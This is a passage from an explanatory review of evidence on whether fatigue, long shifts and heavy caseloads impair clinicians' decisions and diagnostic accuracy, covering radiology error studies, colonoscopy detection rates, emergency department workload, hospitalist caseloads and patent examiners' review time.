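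The Swedish study's comparison around breaks is the weaker of its two tests. The researchers had no record of breaks, so they treated any gap of 8 to 40 minutes between calls as one. If nurses spent some of these gaps on paperwork, a real benefit of rest would look smaller than it is. The nurses also used software that guided them through a caller's symptoms, which may have kept their ratings steady when they were tired.

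### Which option is the easier one?

Researchers have explained most of the changes in these studies, both increases and decreases, as a move towards the easier option. Linder's explanation is that tired doctors prescribe antibiotics because refusing takes effort, while Gutman and colleagues suggest that tired doctors refuse soldiers sick leave because refusing suits the army. But a soldier who wants a day off may argue just as hard as a patient who wants antibiotics, so Linder's reasoning would predict more sick leave late in the day. At one point the military paper refers to duty exemptions "rising" later in the day, although its figures show that they fell.

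Tests and painkillers raise the same difficulty. Trinh and colleagues expected tired doctors to avoid decisions and so order fewer tests, whereas Gutman and colleagues treated extra X-rays as a possible sign of fatigue. Opioid prescribing rose over the working day in the American study, but Andersson and colleagues' list of findings that seem to fit decision fatigue also includes fewer painkiller prescriptions on night shifts. If both more and fewer prescriptions can count as evidence, a change in prescribing does little to test the theory.

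A prediction made in advance prevents this if it names one direction. Trinh and colleagues and Maier and colleagues both state their predictions in their papers, which is a weaker safeguard than registering them before seeing the data. But two of the five predictions by Maier and colleagues failed, so they clearly did not tailor them to the results.

Registration alone is not enough either. According to Communications Psychology's *Peer Review File*, in the first draft the Swedish team predicted that tired nurses would use both the highest and the lowest urgency ratings more often, and that calls could become either shorter or longer. Two reviewers, Julia Allan and Mona Maier, who led the Scottish and Australian studies, objected that some of the predictions were mutually exclusive. Another reviewer wanted the arbitrary ones dropped from the main test. The team settled on two main predictions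 and kept call length as an exploratory question. Calls turned out to be very slightly longer before a break and very slightly shorter near the end of a shift, and either result alone could have been interpreted as fatigue.

Tired doctors may also react in opposite ways. Schiessl, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Intensive care physicians’ experiences of decision fatigue*, interviewed 19 doctors at a German hospital. Some said they became more impulsive when tired, while others said they put decisions off or passed them to the next shift. Many felt that fatigue affected emergencies and grave decisions less, because emergencies follow practised routines and teams make grave decisions together. The interviews describe how doctors experience fatigue and don't measure how often it changes what they do. But if these accounts are accurate, opposite changes could cancel out in an average over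 many doctors. Comparing each person with their own usual choice, as Andersson and colleagues did, guards against this.

An easier decision may also be a better one. Maier and colleagues cite a study in which doctors ordered fewer prostate cancer screening tests as the day went on. Its title describes this screening as "low-value", so patients seen later may have been spared a test they did not need.

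### Adding up 82 studies

Maier, Powell and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review of the effects of decision fatigue in healthcare professionals*, searched eight databases and included 82 studies, of which 72 were quantitative, eight were expert discussions, one was qualitative and one was a review. They assessed quality with standard checklists, the Mixed Methods Appraisal Tool and those from JBI. They concluded that researchers had defined decision fatigue inconsistently and measured it inadequately.

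One proposed definition of decision fatigue is a tendency to make less effortful decisions as the burden of earlier effortful decisions builds up. To meet this definition, a study would have to show that the later decisions took less effort and that the earlier decisions were the reason, which appointment times alone can't establish.

The review reports that 45% of quantitative tests for decision fatigue found significant effects. If fatigue had no effect and nothing else changed over the day, chance would make only about 5% of tests significant, and half of those would point the wrong way. But very different situations could produce the same 45%. Fatigue might affect every clinic, but the studies might be so small that each had only a 45% chance of detecting it. Or it might affect none, and the significant results might come from changes in case mix and from journals' preference for striking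 findings.

Counting significant results also ignores the size of the effects and the quality of the studies. With two million consultations, a difference of 0.7 percentage points in emergency referrals counts as a success, just as a 16-point drop in cancer screening does. A preregistered null result counts as one failure, even if it casts doubt on many weaker studies. The tally also depends on the counting rules. In the Australian study, four of the five results for 2013 to 2016 were significant, but only three supported the theory. Averaging effect sizes would be better in principle, but it would make sense only for studies that measure similar decisions, use the same definition of the easier option and account for case mix. There are still very few of these.

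The Swedish test should therefore weigh more than the 45% figure, at least on whether several hours of work strongly affect how nurses judge urgency. It is less informative about decisions that a clinician can skip, because a nurse has to deal with every call. A real decline is most likely in preventive care. Statins, osteoporosis drugs and orders for breast screening all became less common later in the day, as the theory predicts, and a doctor can easily leave them for another visit. To learn whether tiredness or a full waiting room causes the decline, researchers would need to compare doctors who are late in their session but on schedule with doctors who have just started but are already behind.

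## Do doctors miss more on scans and examinations late in the day?

Studies of image reading are the best evidence on whether experts become less accurate over a long day, and not just more inclined towards one option. Researchers can often establish whether a scan shows a fracture or a tumour and then check whether the reader found it, whereas they cannot tell from appointment records whether a prescription written at 4 p.m. was a mistake. These studies include experiments with known answers and analyses of real work in which a second doctor checks the first one's reports.

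### Before and after a day's work

For *Long Radiology Workdays Reduce Detection and Accommodation Accuracy* (2010), Krupinski, Berbaum and colleagues asked 40 radiologists and residents (doctors training as radiologists) to look for fractures in 60 bone examinations, half of which had them. Each reader read the set once before a day of clinical work and once after. Their average accuracy, measured by the area under the ROC curve (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance), fell from 0.885 to 0.852, a statistically significant drop.

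The curve shows how many false alarms a reader makes for a given share of hits. Readers rate how confident they are that each case is abnormal. Counting only the most confident ratings as a yes gives few hits and few false alarms, and lowering the cut-off gives more of both. The area under the curve is the chance that a reader rates a randomly chosen abnormal case higher than a randomly chosen normal one. This area is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect reading. The 60 cases form 900 pairs of one fractured and one normal case, and the average reader ranked about 797 pairs correctly before work and 767 after.

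A reader who only becomes more cautious rates every case lower but keeps the cases in the same order, so the area under the ROC curve stays the same. The drop in area therefore suggests that readers became worse at telling fractures from normal cases. If their impressions follow normal curves with the same spread, d' fell from about 1.70 to 1.48. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, a reader would then catch 66% of the fractures before work and 58% after it. Krupinski called the difference small, "on the order of 4%", in Diagnostic Imaging's *Radiologists' Diagnostic Accuracy Drops*. That figure refers to the area, and even a small change in area can mean noticeably more missed fractures, at least in a test set as difficult as this one.

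The team then tested a different task in *Do Long Radiology Workdays Affect Nodule Detection in Dynamic CT Interpretation?* (Krupinski, Berbaum and colleagues, 2012). In this study, 22 radiologists and 22 residents looked for small growths called nodules in 100 short chest CT sequences, which scrolled past at a fixed speed. Accuracy again fell after a day's work. Readers also searched ten sequences at their own pace, and the time they took on these did not change significantly.

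In the nodule experiment, accuracy seems to have fallen mainly among the residents. Theirs dropped from 79% to 75%, according to Taylor-Phillips and Stinton, while the specialists showed no significant drop. Experience may protect readers because specialists need less effort to recognise a nodule. But a significant drop in one group and a non-significant one in the other does not show that the two groups differ, and 22 readers per group is a small sample for testing that.

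In a third experiment by the same researchers, tired radiologists detected major fractures as accurately as rested ones. Twenty radiologists who had worked for eight hours examined CT scans of patients with multiple injuries. Their area under the curve for major fractures was 0.945, compared with 0.944 for 20 rested radiologists from earlier studies. This comparison is weaker than the other two because different people did the tired and rested readings. Still, it makes sense that tired radiologists would miss hairline fractures before they missed major ones.

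### Strained eyes and slower searches

Tired eyes are one possible reason for the losses. The readers in the fracture experiment focused less accurately on a target after a day's work, although their focus was no more variable. In the nodule experiment, the researchers measured dark vergence, the angle at which the two eyes come to rest when there is nothing to look at. This angle was larger and more variable after work, which is a sign of strain.

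The fracture experiment doesn't show that eye strain caused the lower accuracy, although Diagnostic Imaging's report presented it as the cause. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton point out that the researchers did not test whether accuracy fell most among the readers with the most strain or fatigue. Eye strain could increase and accuracy could fall over a day for separate reasons.

Eye-tracking suggests that tired readers search less efficiently. Krupinski (2014), in *Human Factors and Human-Computer Considerations in Teleradiology and Telepathology*, reports that late in the day, readers viewed a subset of the bone images for longer and took longer to first look at a fracture, whether or not they reported it. If they had been saving effort, they would probably have finished sooner.

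Readers slowed down much more after a night shift. Hanna and colleagues tested 12 radiologists and residents on 20 bone X-rays, once after a nine-hour day shift and once after a nine-hour night shift. *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging* reports that the average viewing time rose from 24.8 to 35.9 seconds per case, and the time to find a fracture rose from 11.1 to 14.9 seconds. The area under the curve fell from 0.926 to 0.806, more than three times the drop over a working day in the fracture experiment.

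Both readings followed nine hours of work, so hours at work cannot explain the difference. The body clock and lost sleep are more likely explanations. The size of the drop is uncertain because only five of the 20 X-rays were normal. Each reader's area under the ROC curve therefore depends on 75 pairs of one normal and one abnormal X-ray, and rating one normal X-ray differently could affect 15 of them.

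### Errors by hour of shift

Records of real work contain far more scans. Many of these records come from teleradiology companies, whose radiologists read scans for distant hospitals, often at night. They send a preliminary report, and a radiologist at the hospital later writes the final one. If the two reports differ in a way that could matter to the patient, the company counts the difference as a major discrepancy.

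*Effect of Shift, Schedule, and Volume on Interpretive Accuracy* (2018) covers 2,922,377 examinations from one such company, with 4,294 major discrepancies, or 0.15%. The earlier figure, that errors happened an average of 8.97 hours into the shift, comes from this study's summary. But Health Imaging's *Long hours, high volumes escalate likelihood of radiologist error* gives 8.97 hours as the average length of shifts that contained an error, compared with 7.98 hours for shifts without one. The second version is more plausible, because if errors happened nine hours in on average, the shifts containing them would have to average more than nine hours.

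A difference of one hour in shift length is weak evidence of fatigue, because a longer shift gives a radiologist more time to make mistakes. If errors occurred at a constant rate, however long the radiologist had been working, the average length of a shift with an error would be the ordinary average plus the variance divided by that average. With an ordinary average of 7.98 hours and the standard deviation of 2.63 hours found in shifts without errors, this gives 7.98 + 2.63²/7.98, or about 8.85 hours. That is close to the observed figure, so nearly all of the difference would have appeared even if nobody had tired.

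The peak in errors after the tenth hour is better evidence of a decline, because many shifts had ended by then. But calculating the risk also requires knowing how many scans the radiologists read in each hour.

*Assessment of Interpretation Accuracy as a Function of Timing during Radiologists' Shift* (Michel and Shields, 2010) covers 19 radiologists at a teleradiology company who worked from 9 p.m. to 7 a.m. for seven nights in a row. The company upheld 167 discrepancies among 60,816 scans from the first two hours of the shift, and 208 among 61,595 scans from the last two. The rate was 23% higher at the end of the shift (0.34%, up from 0.27%), and by a simple test, the probability of a difference that large by chance is just under 5%. Michel and Shields nevertheless concluded that timing did not harm accuracy. Michel was an officer of the company and Shields an employee.

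Residents on long shifts show a larger change. Ruutiainen and colleagues analysed 8,062 scans that ten residents read on shifts of more than ten hours. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton report that a senior radiologist later found a major discrepancy in 2% of the residents' reports from the last two hours, compared with 1% of the earlier ones. According to the review *Errors in Radiology*, 29% of the errors fell in the last two hours of 12-hour night shifts. That share would have been 17% if scans had arrived evenly and the error rate had stayed constant.

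### Day and night

The largest comparison of day and night is *Daytime, evening, and overnight* (Zhou, Hanna and colleagues, 2023), which covers 5,883,980 teleradiology scans. For common imaging, such as X-rays, ultrasound and ordinary CT, the rate of major discrepancies was 0.13% by day and 0.14% overnight. For advanced imaging, such as MRI and CT scans of blood vessels, the rate was 0.15% by day, 0.20% in the evening and 0.23% overnight.

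The difference between day and overnight was statistically significant for both kinds of imaging, but with millions of scans, even a very small difference can be significant. For common imaging, there was one extra major discrepancy per 10,000 scans overnight. Zhou and colleagues report a relative risk of 0.57 for common scans read by day, which would mean 43% fewer major discrepancies than overnight. The raw rates differ by only about 7%, so most of the 43% reduction must come from the statistical model. For advanced imaging, the reported relative risk of 0.66 matches the raw rates.

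Patel and colleagues found that fellows, doctors who have finished general training and are specialising, made more errors reading CT scans at night. Diagnostic Imaging's *Night Shift CT Interpretation Errors More Common* reports that 32 fellows read 10,090 scans outside regular hours. They made errors that affected patients' later care in 2% of scans during daytime assignments and 3% in the evening and overnight. The rate rose from 2.5% in the first half of the night to 3.7% in the second.

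| Readers | Comparison | Rate | Extra errors or discrepancies per 10,000 scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleradiologists, common imaging | Day and overnight | 0.13% and 0.14% | 1 |
| Teleradiologists, advanced imaging | Day and overnight | 0.15% and 0.23% | 8 |
| Teleradiologists on night shifts | First and last two hours | 0.27% and 0.34% | 6 |
| Fellows, CT | Day and night | 2% and 3% | 100 |
| Residents on long shifts | Earlier hours and last two hours | 1% and 2% | 100 |

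The studies found far more extra errors among trainees, partly because of how they counted errors. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* (Brady, 2016) cites an everyday error rate of 3% to 5% among radiologists, more than twenty times the rate in the large teleradiology databases. Those databases contain only disagreements that somebody noticed and reported and that a committee then upheld. If they omit most errors by day and night alike, the real difference between day and night could be many times larger than one in 10,000. In that case, the ratio of the night error rate to the day rate is more informative. It ranges from about 1.1 for common imaging to about 1.5 for advanced imaging and for the fellows' CT scans.

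It is also hard to compare error rates by time of day because patients who need an MRI at 3 a.m. are probably sicker than those who have one at 3 p.m., and their scans may be harder to read.

### Studies without a late decline

Some studies found no significant rise in errors at night. *Correction* (Huhtanen, Nyman and colleagues, 2024) corrects the results of an earlier article on 1,006 X-rays of arms, legs and hips. Doctors detected 89% of the abnormal X-rays by day and 84% in the evening and at night. The false-alarm rate was 8% by day and 9% later. Residents' detection rate fell by eight percentage points and specialists' by four. None of these differences was statistically significant.

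Detection may still have changed. A rough calculation puts the overall difference anywhere between a gain of 2 points and a loss of 12. The five-point drop is large enough to matter to patients, but the study was too small to confirm it. The teleradiology study by Zhou and colleagues was large enough to confirm a difference in common imaging, but that difference hardly matters unless the database missed many errors.

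Other studies found fewer errors late in the day or at night. *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging* describes an analysis by Sammer and colleagues of learning opportunities, which are cases that a radiologist's colleagues pick out as instructive. Paediatric radiologists had the highest rate of these cases between 5 and 10 p.m. and the lowest between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m., even though the overnight radiologists read the most scans per hour. Radiologists who choose night work may be unusually good at staying alert, or colleagues may pick out fewer of their cases.

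*Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists* found that senior radiologists at a Shanghai hospital corrected 28.9% of junior colleagues' reports from the first three hours of the day shift and 22.2% of those from the last five. On night shifts, the rate fell from 22.9% before 2 a.m. to 19.0% afterwards. The juniors may have improved as they warmed up and got feedback. Late at night they also had more time for each report, because the number of reports dropped from about 30 an hour to about 10.

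The senior radiologists reviewed the reports during their own shifts, so they could have been getting tired too, and a tired reviewer may overlook mistakes. For example, if juniors make mistakes in 25% of reports early in the shift and 30% late, while the share that seniors catch falls from 90% to 70%, the correction rate drops from 22.5% to 21%. The juniors then seem to improve although they are getting worse. Two other senior radiologists checked the corrections afterwards, but this could only remove unnecessary corrections, not find missed mistakes.

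Even rested reviewers are a poor reference standard. Brady describes an experiment in which three experienced radiologists reread 60 CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis without seeing the original reports. They had major disagreements with 26% of their colleagues' reports and 32% of their own. Such disagreement does not by itself create a difference between day and night, but night work will look worse than it is if fresh radiologists check the night's reports in the morning and tired ones check the day's reports in the evening.

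### Colonoscopy

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and removes any suspicious growths. The most important are adenomas, which can turn into cancer. A laboratory confirms what each growth is, so researchers can compare the adenoma detection rate, which is the share of examinations in which doctors find at least one adenoma. Nobody knows how many adenomas doctors miss, but if morning and afternoon patients are alike, a lower rate in the afternoon means that doctors missed more then.

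*Adenomas Are Detected More Often in Morning Than in Afternoon Colonoscopy* (Sanaka et al., 2009) reported adenomas in 29.3% of morning patients and 25.3% of afternoon patients, among 3,619 examinations. If the two groups were alike, morning examinations would have found adenomas in about four more of every hundred afternoon patients. Fatigue could explain the difference, but so could a less clean bowel, which hides growths. When patients take all their laxative the evening before, the bowel is often less clean by the afternoon.

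The title of a later study by Gurudu and colleagues (2011) states the opposite result: *Adenoma Detection Rate Is Not Influenced by the Timing of Colonoscopy When Performed in Half-Day Blocks*. Both findings can be true if the decline depends on how long a doctor has worked, since a doctor who starts at midday is still fresh in the early afternoon.

AI software may remove the decline. Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of the Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Association Between Time of Day and Colonoscopy Quality*, reanalysed two randomised trials with 1,780 patients in total. Without AI, doctors found adenomas in 13.7% of patients seen early in a half-day session and 5.7% of those seen late. With AI, the rates were 23.0% and 22.1%.

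Patients were randomly assigned to examinations with or without AI, so the higher detection rates with AI are convincing. The fall in detection without AI is less certain, because patients were not randomly assigned to early or late examinations, and the 5.7% represents only 15 patients with adenomas. Still, the difference between the falls with and without AI is larger than would be likely by chance alone. Both trials took place in China, and the patients' average age was under 50, which helps to explain the low detection rates.

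In one of the two trials, the software monitored how fast the doctor withdrew the camera and warned when part of the bowel had passed unseen, rather than pointing out growths. If doctors rush late in a session, such a system could restore their performance by slowing them down, even if their ability to recognise an adenoma never changed.

### Lower sensitivity or a stricter criterion?

Doctors' accuracy can also change within a single reading session. In *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time*, Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues (2014) reanalysed six experiments, including the two by Krupinski's team on fractures and nodules, to estimate how the rates of hits and false alarms changed between the first and last case of a session. Changes are in percentage points, and asterisks mark those that are statistically significant.

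| Images in one session | Change in hits | Change in false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 100 chest X-rays | −8* | −5 |
| 60 bone X-rays | −1 | −27* |
| 100 chest CT sequences | −41* | −3 |
| 50 mammograms | −7 | −7 |
| 27 mammograms | +15* | −8* |

Estimated false alarms fell in every row, but no single explanation fits all the changes. With the chest X-rays, hits and false alarms both fell, as if readers were demanding more evidence. With the bone X-rays, readers made fewer false alarms and caught about as many fractures, so they seem to have improved. The CT readers missed far more nodules and made only slightly fewer false alarms, which looks like a loss of sensitivity. In the last quarter of that session, they gave the lowest possible rating to 41% of the sequences with a nodule, compared with 10% in the first quarter.

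The fixed scrolling speed may have contributed, because a CT reader whose attention lapsed could not go back. Case order is another possible cause, since most of the experiments used only a few orders and harder cases may have come late by chance. The researchers also tested many relationships without correcting for the number of tests, and advise caution.

Readers became 9% to 23% faster over a session in every experiment with usable timings. They sped up by 18% in the fracture experiment, but eye-tracking on some of the same images showed that readers viewed them more slowly after a day's work than before it. Time spent in a session and a long working day therefore seem to affect readers differently. Within a session they get quicker and usually call fewer cases abnormal, perhaps because they have learnt what the test is like. After a full day or night they search more slowly and become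 slightly worse at telling normal from abnormal.

A change in criterion appears in some real work late in the day. Stinton and colleagues analysed part of the data from the large English trial of mammogram reading order. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton report that women whose mammograms were read between 5 p.m. and about 1 a.m. were 1.07 times as likely to be called back for more tests as those whose mammograms were read at other times. The cancer detection rate did not differ significantly. Evening readers may have become slightly more willing to call women back, whereas readers become more cautious during a long test session.

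Radiologists also become more cautious after finding one abnormality. In *The Impact of Fatigue on Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography*, 20 radiologists near the end of a working day read 64 chest images with and without an added nodule. With the nodule present, they reported fewer of the other abnormalities and made fewer false alarms. The researchers attribute this to a stricter threshold for reporting abnormalities, and suggest that fatigue itself reduces correct detections more than false alarms. But all the readings took place late in the day, so the experiment had no rested readings of its own for comparison.

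Doctors probably lose a little sensitivity over an ordinary working day, about 0.03 in the area under the curve on difficult images. Residents probably lose more than specialists, who may lose almost nothing on obvious injuries. The loss is probably greater on night shifts, especially for trainees and on complex scans, but the one experiment that found a large drop had only 12 readers.

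## Does a heavy caseload do harm apart from long hours?

Heavy caseloads and long hours often go together, but a doctor can be overwhelmed in the first hour of a shift and have little to do in the tenth. Researchers can separate the two in several ways. Patients arrive at emergency departments unpredictably, so the same doctor at the same point in a shift may have two patients one day and seven the next. On hospital wards, the number of patients per doctor varies from day to day. A patent office can change how many hours it allows an examiner for each application without changing the length of the working day. These comparisons show fairly clearly that workload changes decisions, but the evidence that it harms patients is much weaker.

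### Thinking less and testing more

*Thinking versus Doing* (Handel, Heizlsperger and colleagues, 2026) analysed 76,001 adult visits to the emergency department of the University of California, San Francisco, between July 2017 and June 2019. It studied cognitive load, by which it means the demands that a doctor's other patients make on her attention.

To measure a doctor's load, the researchers first predicted how much work each patient would need, in orders, note-writing and specialist consultations. The predictions used only information available before a doctor took the case, such as the main complaint, vital signs and the triage nurse's urgency score. Counting actual orders would have been circular, because an overloaded doctor may order more. A doctor's load at any moment was the total predicted work for the other patients she had dealt with in the previous 90 minutes. About 86% of the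 variation in load came from the number of patients, and the rest from how complex they were.

Doctors in this department pick the next patient from a shared board, usually the one who has waited longest among the most urgent. At that point they see only the complaint and the urgency score, so they can't easily save simple cases for busy moments. Patient characteristics explained 18% of the variation in the number of tests, but less than 0.5% of the variation in whether the patient got a doctor who orders many tests. A similar check on doctors' load also found only small imbalances.

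The main analysis compared each doctor with herself and adjusted for the complaint, the urgency, the hour of the day, the time since the shift began, and the time left in it. Emergency doctors take on fewer patients as the end of a shift approaches, according to a 2018 study by David Chan that Handel and colleagues cite. Without the adjustment for time left, a light load would often coincide with long hours.

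When doctors' load was in the highest fifth, each batch of orders they placed contained 9% more diagnostic tests than when it was in the lowest fifth. They ordered about 18% more of the 25 most common tests and about 17% fewer of the rarer, more targeted ones. Medication orders did not change, so the doctors were not ordering more of everything.

The researchers explain this with a model in which a doctor starts with a range of possible diagnoses and halves it with each step of thinking or testing. Thinking becomes harder as load rises, but ordering a test does not. Suppose a doctor with few patients takes three steps of thinking and then orders one test, which leaves a sixteenth of the range. With many patients, she takes one step of thinking and orders two tests, which leaves an eighth, so she has narrowed the diagnosis less despite ordering more tests. She also orders her first test when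 half the range is still open, so a common, general test suits her better than a targeted one.

This is compatible with doctors in outpatient clinics often ordering fewer tests late in a session, because a routine mammogram can wait for another visit. An emergency doctor has to decide what to do with the patient, and can order a test instead of thinking the case through.

Handel and colleagues also used the first tests a doctor ordered to estimate how far the doctor had narrowed down the diagnosis. An increase of one standard deviation in load reduced this narrowing by 2%, equivalent to an increase of less than 1% in the number of plausible diagnoses. If the estimate is right, load changed what doctors knew much less than it changed which tests they chose.

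### Admissions

Doctors were 28% more likely to admit the same kind of patient to hospital when their load was in the top tenth than when it was in the bottom tenth. The department admitted about 24% of patients overall, so this is roughly the difference between 21% and 27%. A shortage of space probably doesn't explain this, because the department was rarely close to full.

This estimate is less reliable than the one for tests. The researchers used the doctor's highest load during the patient's visit, and a long visit is more likely to include a very busy moment. If a doctor has a 10% chance of being extremely busy in any given hour, a three-hour visit has a 27% chance of including such an hour, and an eight-hour visit has a 57% chance. Sicker patients probably stay longer and need admission more often, so admissions could rise with this measure of load even if load had no effect. Adjusting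 for the complaint and the urgency score would only partly solve this problem. The adjustments listed with the admission results also include the hour of the shift but not the hour of the day. The true effect may well be smaller than 28%.

### Mistakes or sensible caution?

The extra tests and admissions are not necessarily errors. A doctor who has had less time to think may be right to admit someone she would otherwise have sent home.

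Suppose 20 of every 100 patients need a hospital bed. When a doctor has few other patients, she admits 18 of the 20, along with 4 of the 80 who don't need a bed. When she is busy, she admits the same 18 but also 10 of the 80, so her admissions rise from 22 to 28. Her d', a measure of how well she tells the two groups apart, falls from 2.93 to 2.43. She still sends home only two patients who need a bed, because she now admits people on weaker evidence. If she had kept unnecessary admissions at four, she would have sent home about four patients who needed a bed. Her caution is sensible given what she knows, but six more people go into hospital unnecessarily because she has too little time.

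Something like this may have happened in San Francisco. Patients whom doctors admitted because of high load seemed healthier than other admitted patients, with abnormal vital signs about half as often. This is weak evidence of error, since borderline patients are generally healthier than the average admitted patient, whatever the reason for admitting them. Load made no clear difference to how many patients returned within 30 days. The extra admissions may have achieved nothing, or they may have prevented harm that hurried diagnoses would have caused. The study was too small to show whether load affected deaths.

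It is just as hard to tell whether the extra tests were wasted. The share of tests with an abnormal result stayed at about 6% as load rose, but a one-standard-deviation increase in load added only 4% more tests. Even if every additional test had come back normal, the share would have fallen only to about 5.8%.

### More patients on the ward

Hospitalists, doctors who look after patients on hospital wards, often work about a week straight, then have a week off. Kruer, Boyd and colleagues (2025), in *Decision fatigue in hospital medicine*, used this pattern to compare the effect of consecutive days worked with that of the number of patients. They studied 43 hospitalists at two hospitals in the American Midwest over 1,306 working days in January and February 2022. The median was 13 patients a day.

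The researchers recorded whether any of five events occurred on each day:

- A doctor prescribed drugs that work against each other, such as a laxative and an antidiarrhoeal.
- A patient's blood sugar fell below 60 mg/dL.
- A patient received a blood transfusion with a haemoglobin level of 7 g/dL or more, when guidelines may not call for one.
- A doctor prescribed one of three alternative antibiotics to a patient with a recorded penicillin allergy.
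- A doctor ordered a head CT scan for confusion, fainting or a similar symptom.

Each additional patient raised the odds of an event that day by 10.7% (95% confidence interval 2.2% to 19.8%). The odds were 58% higher on days with more than 13 patients than on other days. Thirteen was the median, so the result does not show that it is a safe limit.

A doctor with more patients has more opportunities for an event, however well she treats each of them. At least one event occurred on 23% of days. If every patient had the same independent risk, about 2% a day, going from 13 patients to 14 would raise the odds of an event by about 9%. The observed increase is hardly larger than that, so the study does not show that individual patients received worse care on busy days.

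The number of consecutive days worked made no clear difference. The odds of an event were 2% higher with each extra day, with an interval from 4.5% lower to 9% higher. From the first day to the seventh, that range compounds to about 24% lower to 68% higher, so Kruer and colleagues could have missed a substantial effect. The events are also imperfect signs of error, because a doctor may have had a good reason for a transfusion or a scan.

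A much larger study, *Comparison of Health Outcomes Among Patients Admitted on Busy vs Less Busy Days* (Stevens, Hatfield and colleagues, 2022), compared what happened to patients admitted on each hospitalist's busiest quarter of days with what happened to those admitted on the other days. The busiest days averaged at least six more patients. The study used records of 754,160 hospital admissions under Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people.

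| Outcome | Busiest days | Other days |
|---|---|---|
| Average stay | 5.72 days | 5.63 days |
| Specialist consultations per stay | 1.12 | 1.13 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 17.6% | 17.5% |
| Death within 30 days of admission | 10.5% | 10.7% |

Patients admitted on the busiest days stayed about two hours longer on average but were no more likely to die or to be readmitted. They also saw specialists slightly less often, so the hospitalists do not seem to have made up for having less time to think by consulting specialists more.

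The study had so many patients that even a small rise in deaths should have been visible, if the patients being compared were alike. But it measured the doctor's workload only on the day of admission and counted only Medicare patients. A ward doctor can also return to a patient the next day, which may make one busy day less harmful than in an emergency department.

ACP Hospitalist's *How much work is too much* (2022) describes a study with a similar result. Patients stayed about an hour longer if their hospitalist had 16 patients instead of 13 on the day they were admitted. The risk of readmission did not appear to depend on the hospitalist's workload. One of the researchers, Dr. Djulbegovic, called the link with length of stay very mild and warned that other differences between the patients could explain it.

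### Patent examiners with half the time

The strongest evidence that time pressure lowers the quality of decisions comes from outside medicine. *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2017) follows individual examiners at the American patent office through promotions that reduced their time per application. Between the lowest and highest grades in the study, the time allowed drops from 45.1 hours to 23.4 for inventions in artificial intelligence, and from 19.7 hours to 10.2 for simple tools. Supervisors assign applications more or less at random within a technical field, so promotion should not bring an examiner better inventions.

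Using more than a million applications, Frakes and Wasserman found that the same examiner's grant rate was 10 to 19 percentage points higher at the top grade than at the bottom one, compared with an overall rate of 68%. Shorter reviews led to more grants because the law requires an examiner to grant a patent unless she can give reasons for refusing it. To reject an invention as obvious, she may have to find several earlier inventions and argue that a skilled person would have thought of combining them, whereas a grant needs almost no explanation. As their time shrank, examiners searched less for earlier inventions, and obviousness made up a smaller share of their reasons for rejection.

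Some of the extra patents were probably mistakes. Many inventors also apply to the European and Japanese patent offices, which have similar standards but spend more on each application. Inventions patented in America were 7 percentage points less likely to be approved by both foreign offices when the American examiner was at the top grade than when the examiner was at the bottom one.

A small drop in the foreign approval rate can mean that the additional patents were much weaker. Suppose an examiner first grants 60 of 100 applications, and the foreign offices approve 48% of those, or about 29. Later she grants the same 60 and 15 more, and the foreign offices approve 41% of the 75, or about 31, so they have approved only about two of the additional 15.

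Greater experience does not explain the rise in grants well, because grant rates jumped at promotions and then tended to fall while an examiner stayed at the same grade. Higher pay is also an unlikely explanation, since pay rises within a grade had no such effect. Supervision formally loosens only at the last two promotions, but supervisors may informally check less of an examiner's work before then.

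Frakes and Wasserman (2020) later studied drug patents in *Investing in Ex Ante Regulation*. They looked separately at patents on active ingredients and on secondary features, such as how a patient takes the drug, which are harder to check. A promotion cut an examiner's review time by 10% to 15%. Among the secondary patents an examiner granted, the share also approved in Europe was 9.7 percentage points lower in the year after the promotion than in the year before the promotion. Patents on active ingredients showed no clear change.

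The quality of the secondary patents recovered within about a year, although the examiners still had less time. They may have learned to work faster, or relaxed briefly after being promoted. A 2010 reform helps to distinguish these explanations because it gave every examiner two more hours per application, regardless of promotion. European approval of secondary patents then rose, as expected if lack of time was the problem.

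### Speed, accuracy and quotas

Working faster usually means deciding on less evidence. The invented radiologist in the opening section read ten scans an hour in the morning and twenty in the evening, so her time per scan fell from six minutes to three. If each minute gives her an equally useful and independent impression of the scan, her d' is proportional to the square root of the time she spends on it. Halving that time would cut her d' from 2.32 to 1.64, even if she were fully rested.

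Suppose that half of her scans are abnormal and that she has no bias toward calling a scan normal or abnormal. She would then misjudge about 12% of scans at six minutes each and 21% at three minutes. If her employer requires 80 scans per shift, she can read them in eight hours and make about 10 errors, or in four hours and make about 16. The short shift would be safer only if fatigue added more than six errors to the long one. Limiting working hours without lowering the quota could therefore reduce accuracy.

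The loss would be smaller if most of the useful information came in the first minute. Ordinary records are a poor guide to this because difficult cases take longer and also produce more errors. Tired people can also be both slow and inaccurate, as radiologists were after a night shift in Hanna and colleagues' experiment. To measure the trade-off between speed and accuracy, researchers need to compare similar cases with different time limits, as the patent studies do.

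A quota can also favour one answer over another. The patent office checks examiners' output every two weeks, and granting a patent is quicker than preparing a good rejection. A quota that counted only finished cases would encourage any expert to choose the decision that closes a case soonest.

Sharing cases more evenly could reduce the pressure without cutting the total work. Handel and colleagues simulated sending each new emergency patient to the doctor with the lowest current load. With the same doctors on duty and the same number of patients, tests fell from 4.55 to 3.76 per visit and admissions from 23.8% to 22.2%. Like the main estimate for admissions, the simulation uses the highest load during each visit, so it may exaggerate the benefit.

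## Do breaks, shorter shifts or a changed case order help?

Handel and colleagues tested their remedy only in a simulation. Other researchers have run randomized trials that changed real working conditions. The largest of these trials changed the order in which people read mammograms. Several others shortened trainee doctors' shifts.

### Two readers in opposite orders

In the English breast screening programme, two readers examine each woman's mammograms, and further readers settle any disagreement. If readers become less vigilant over a batch and both read it in the same order, they will be least vigilant for the same women. In *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016) tested whether readers would detect more cancers if one of the two read the batch in reverse order.

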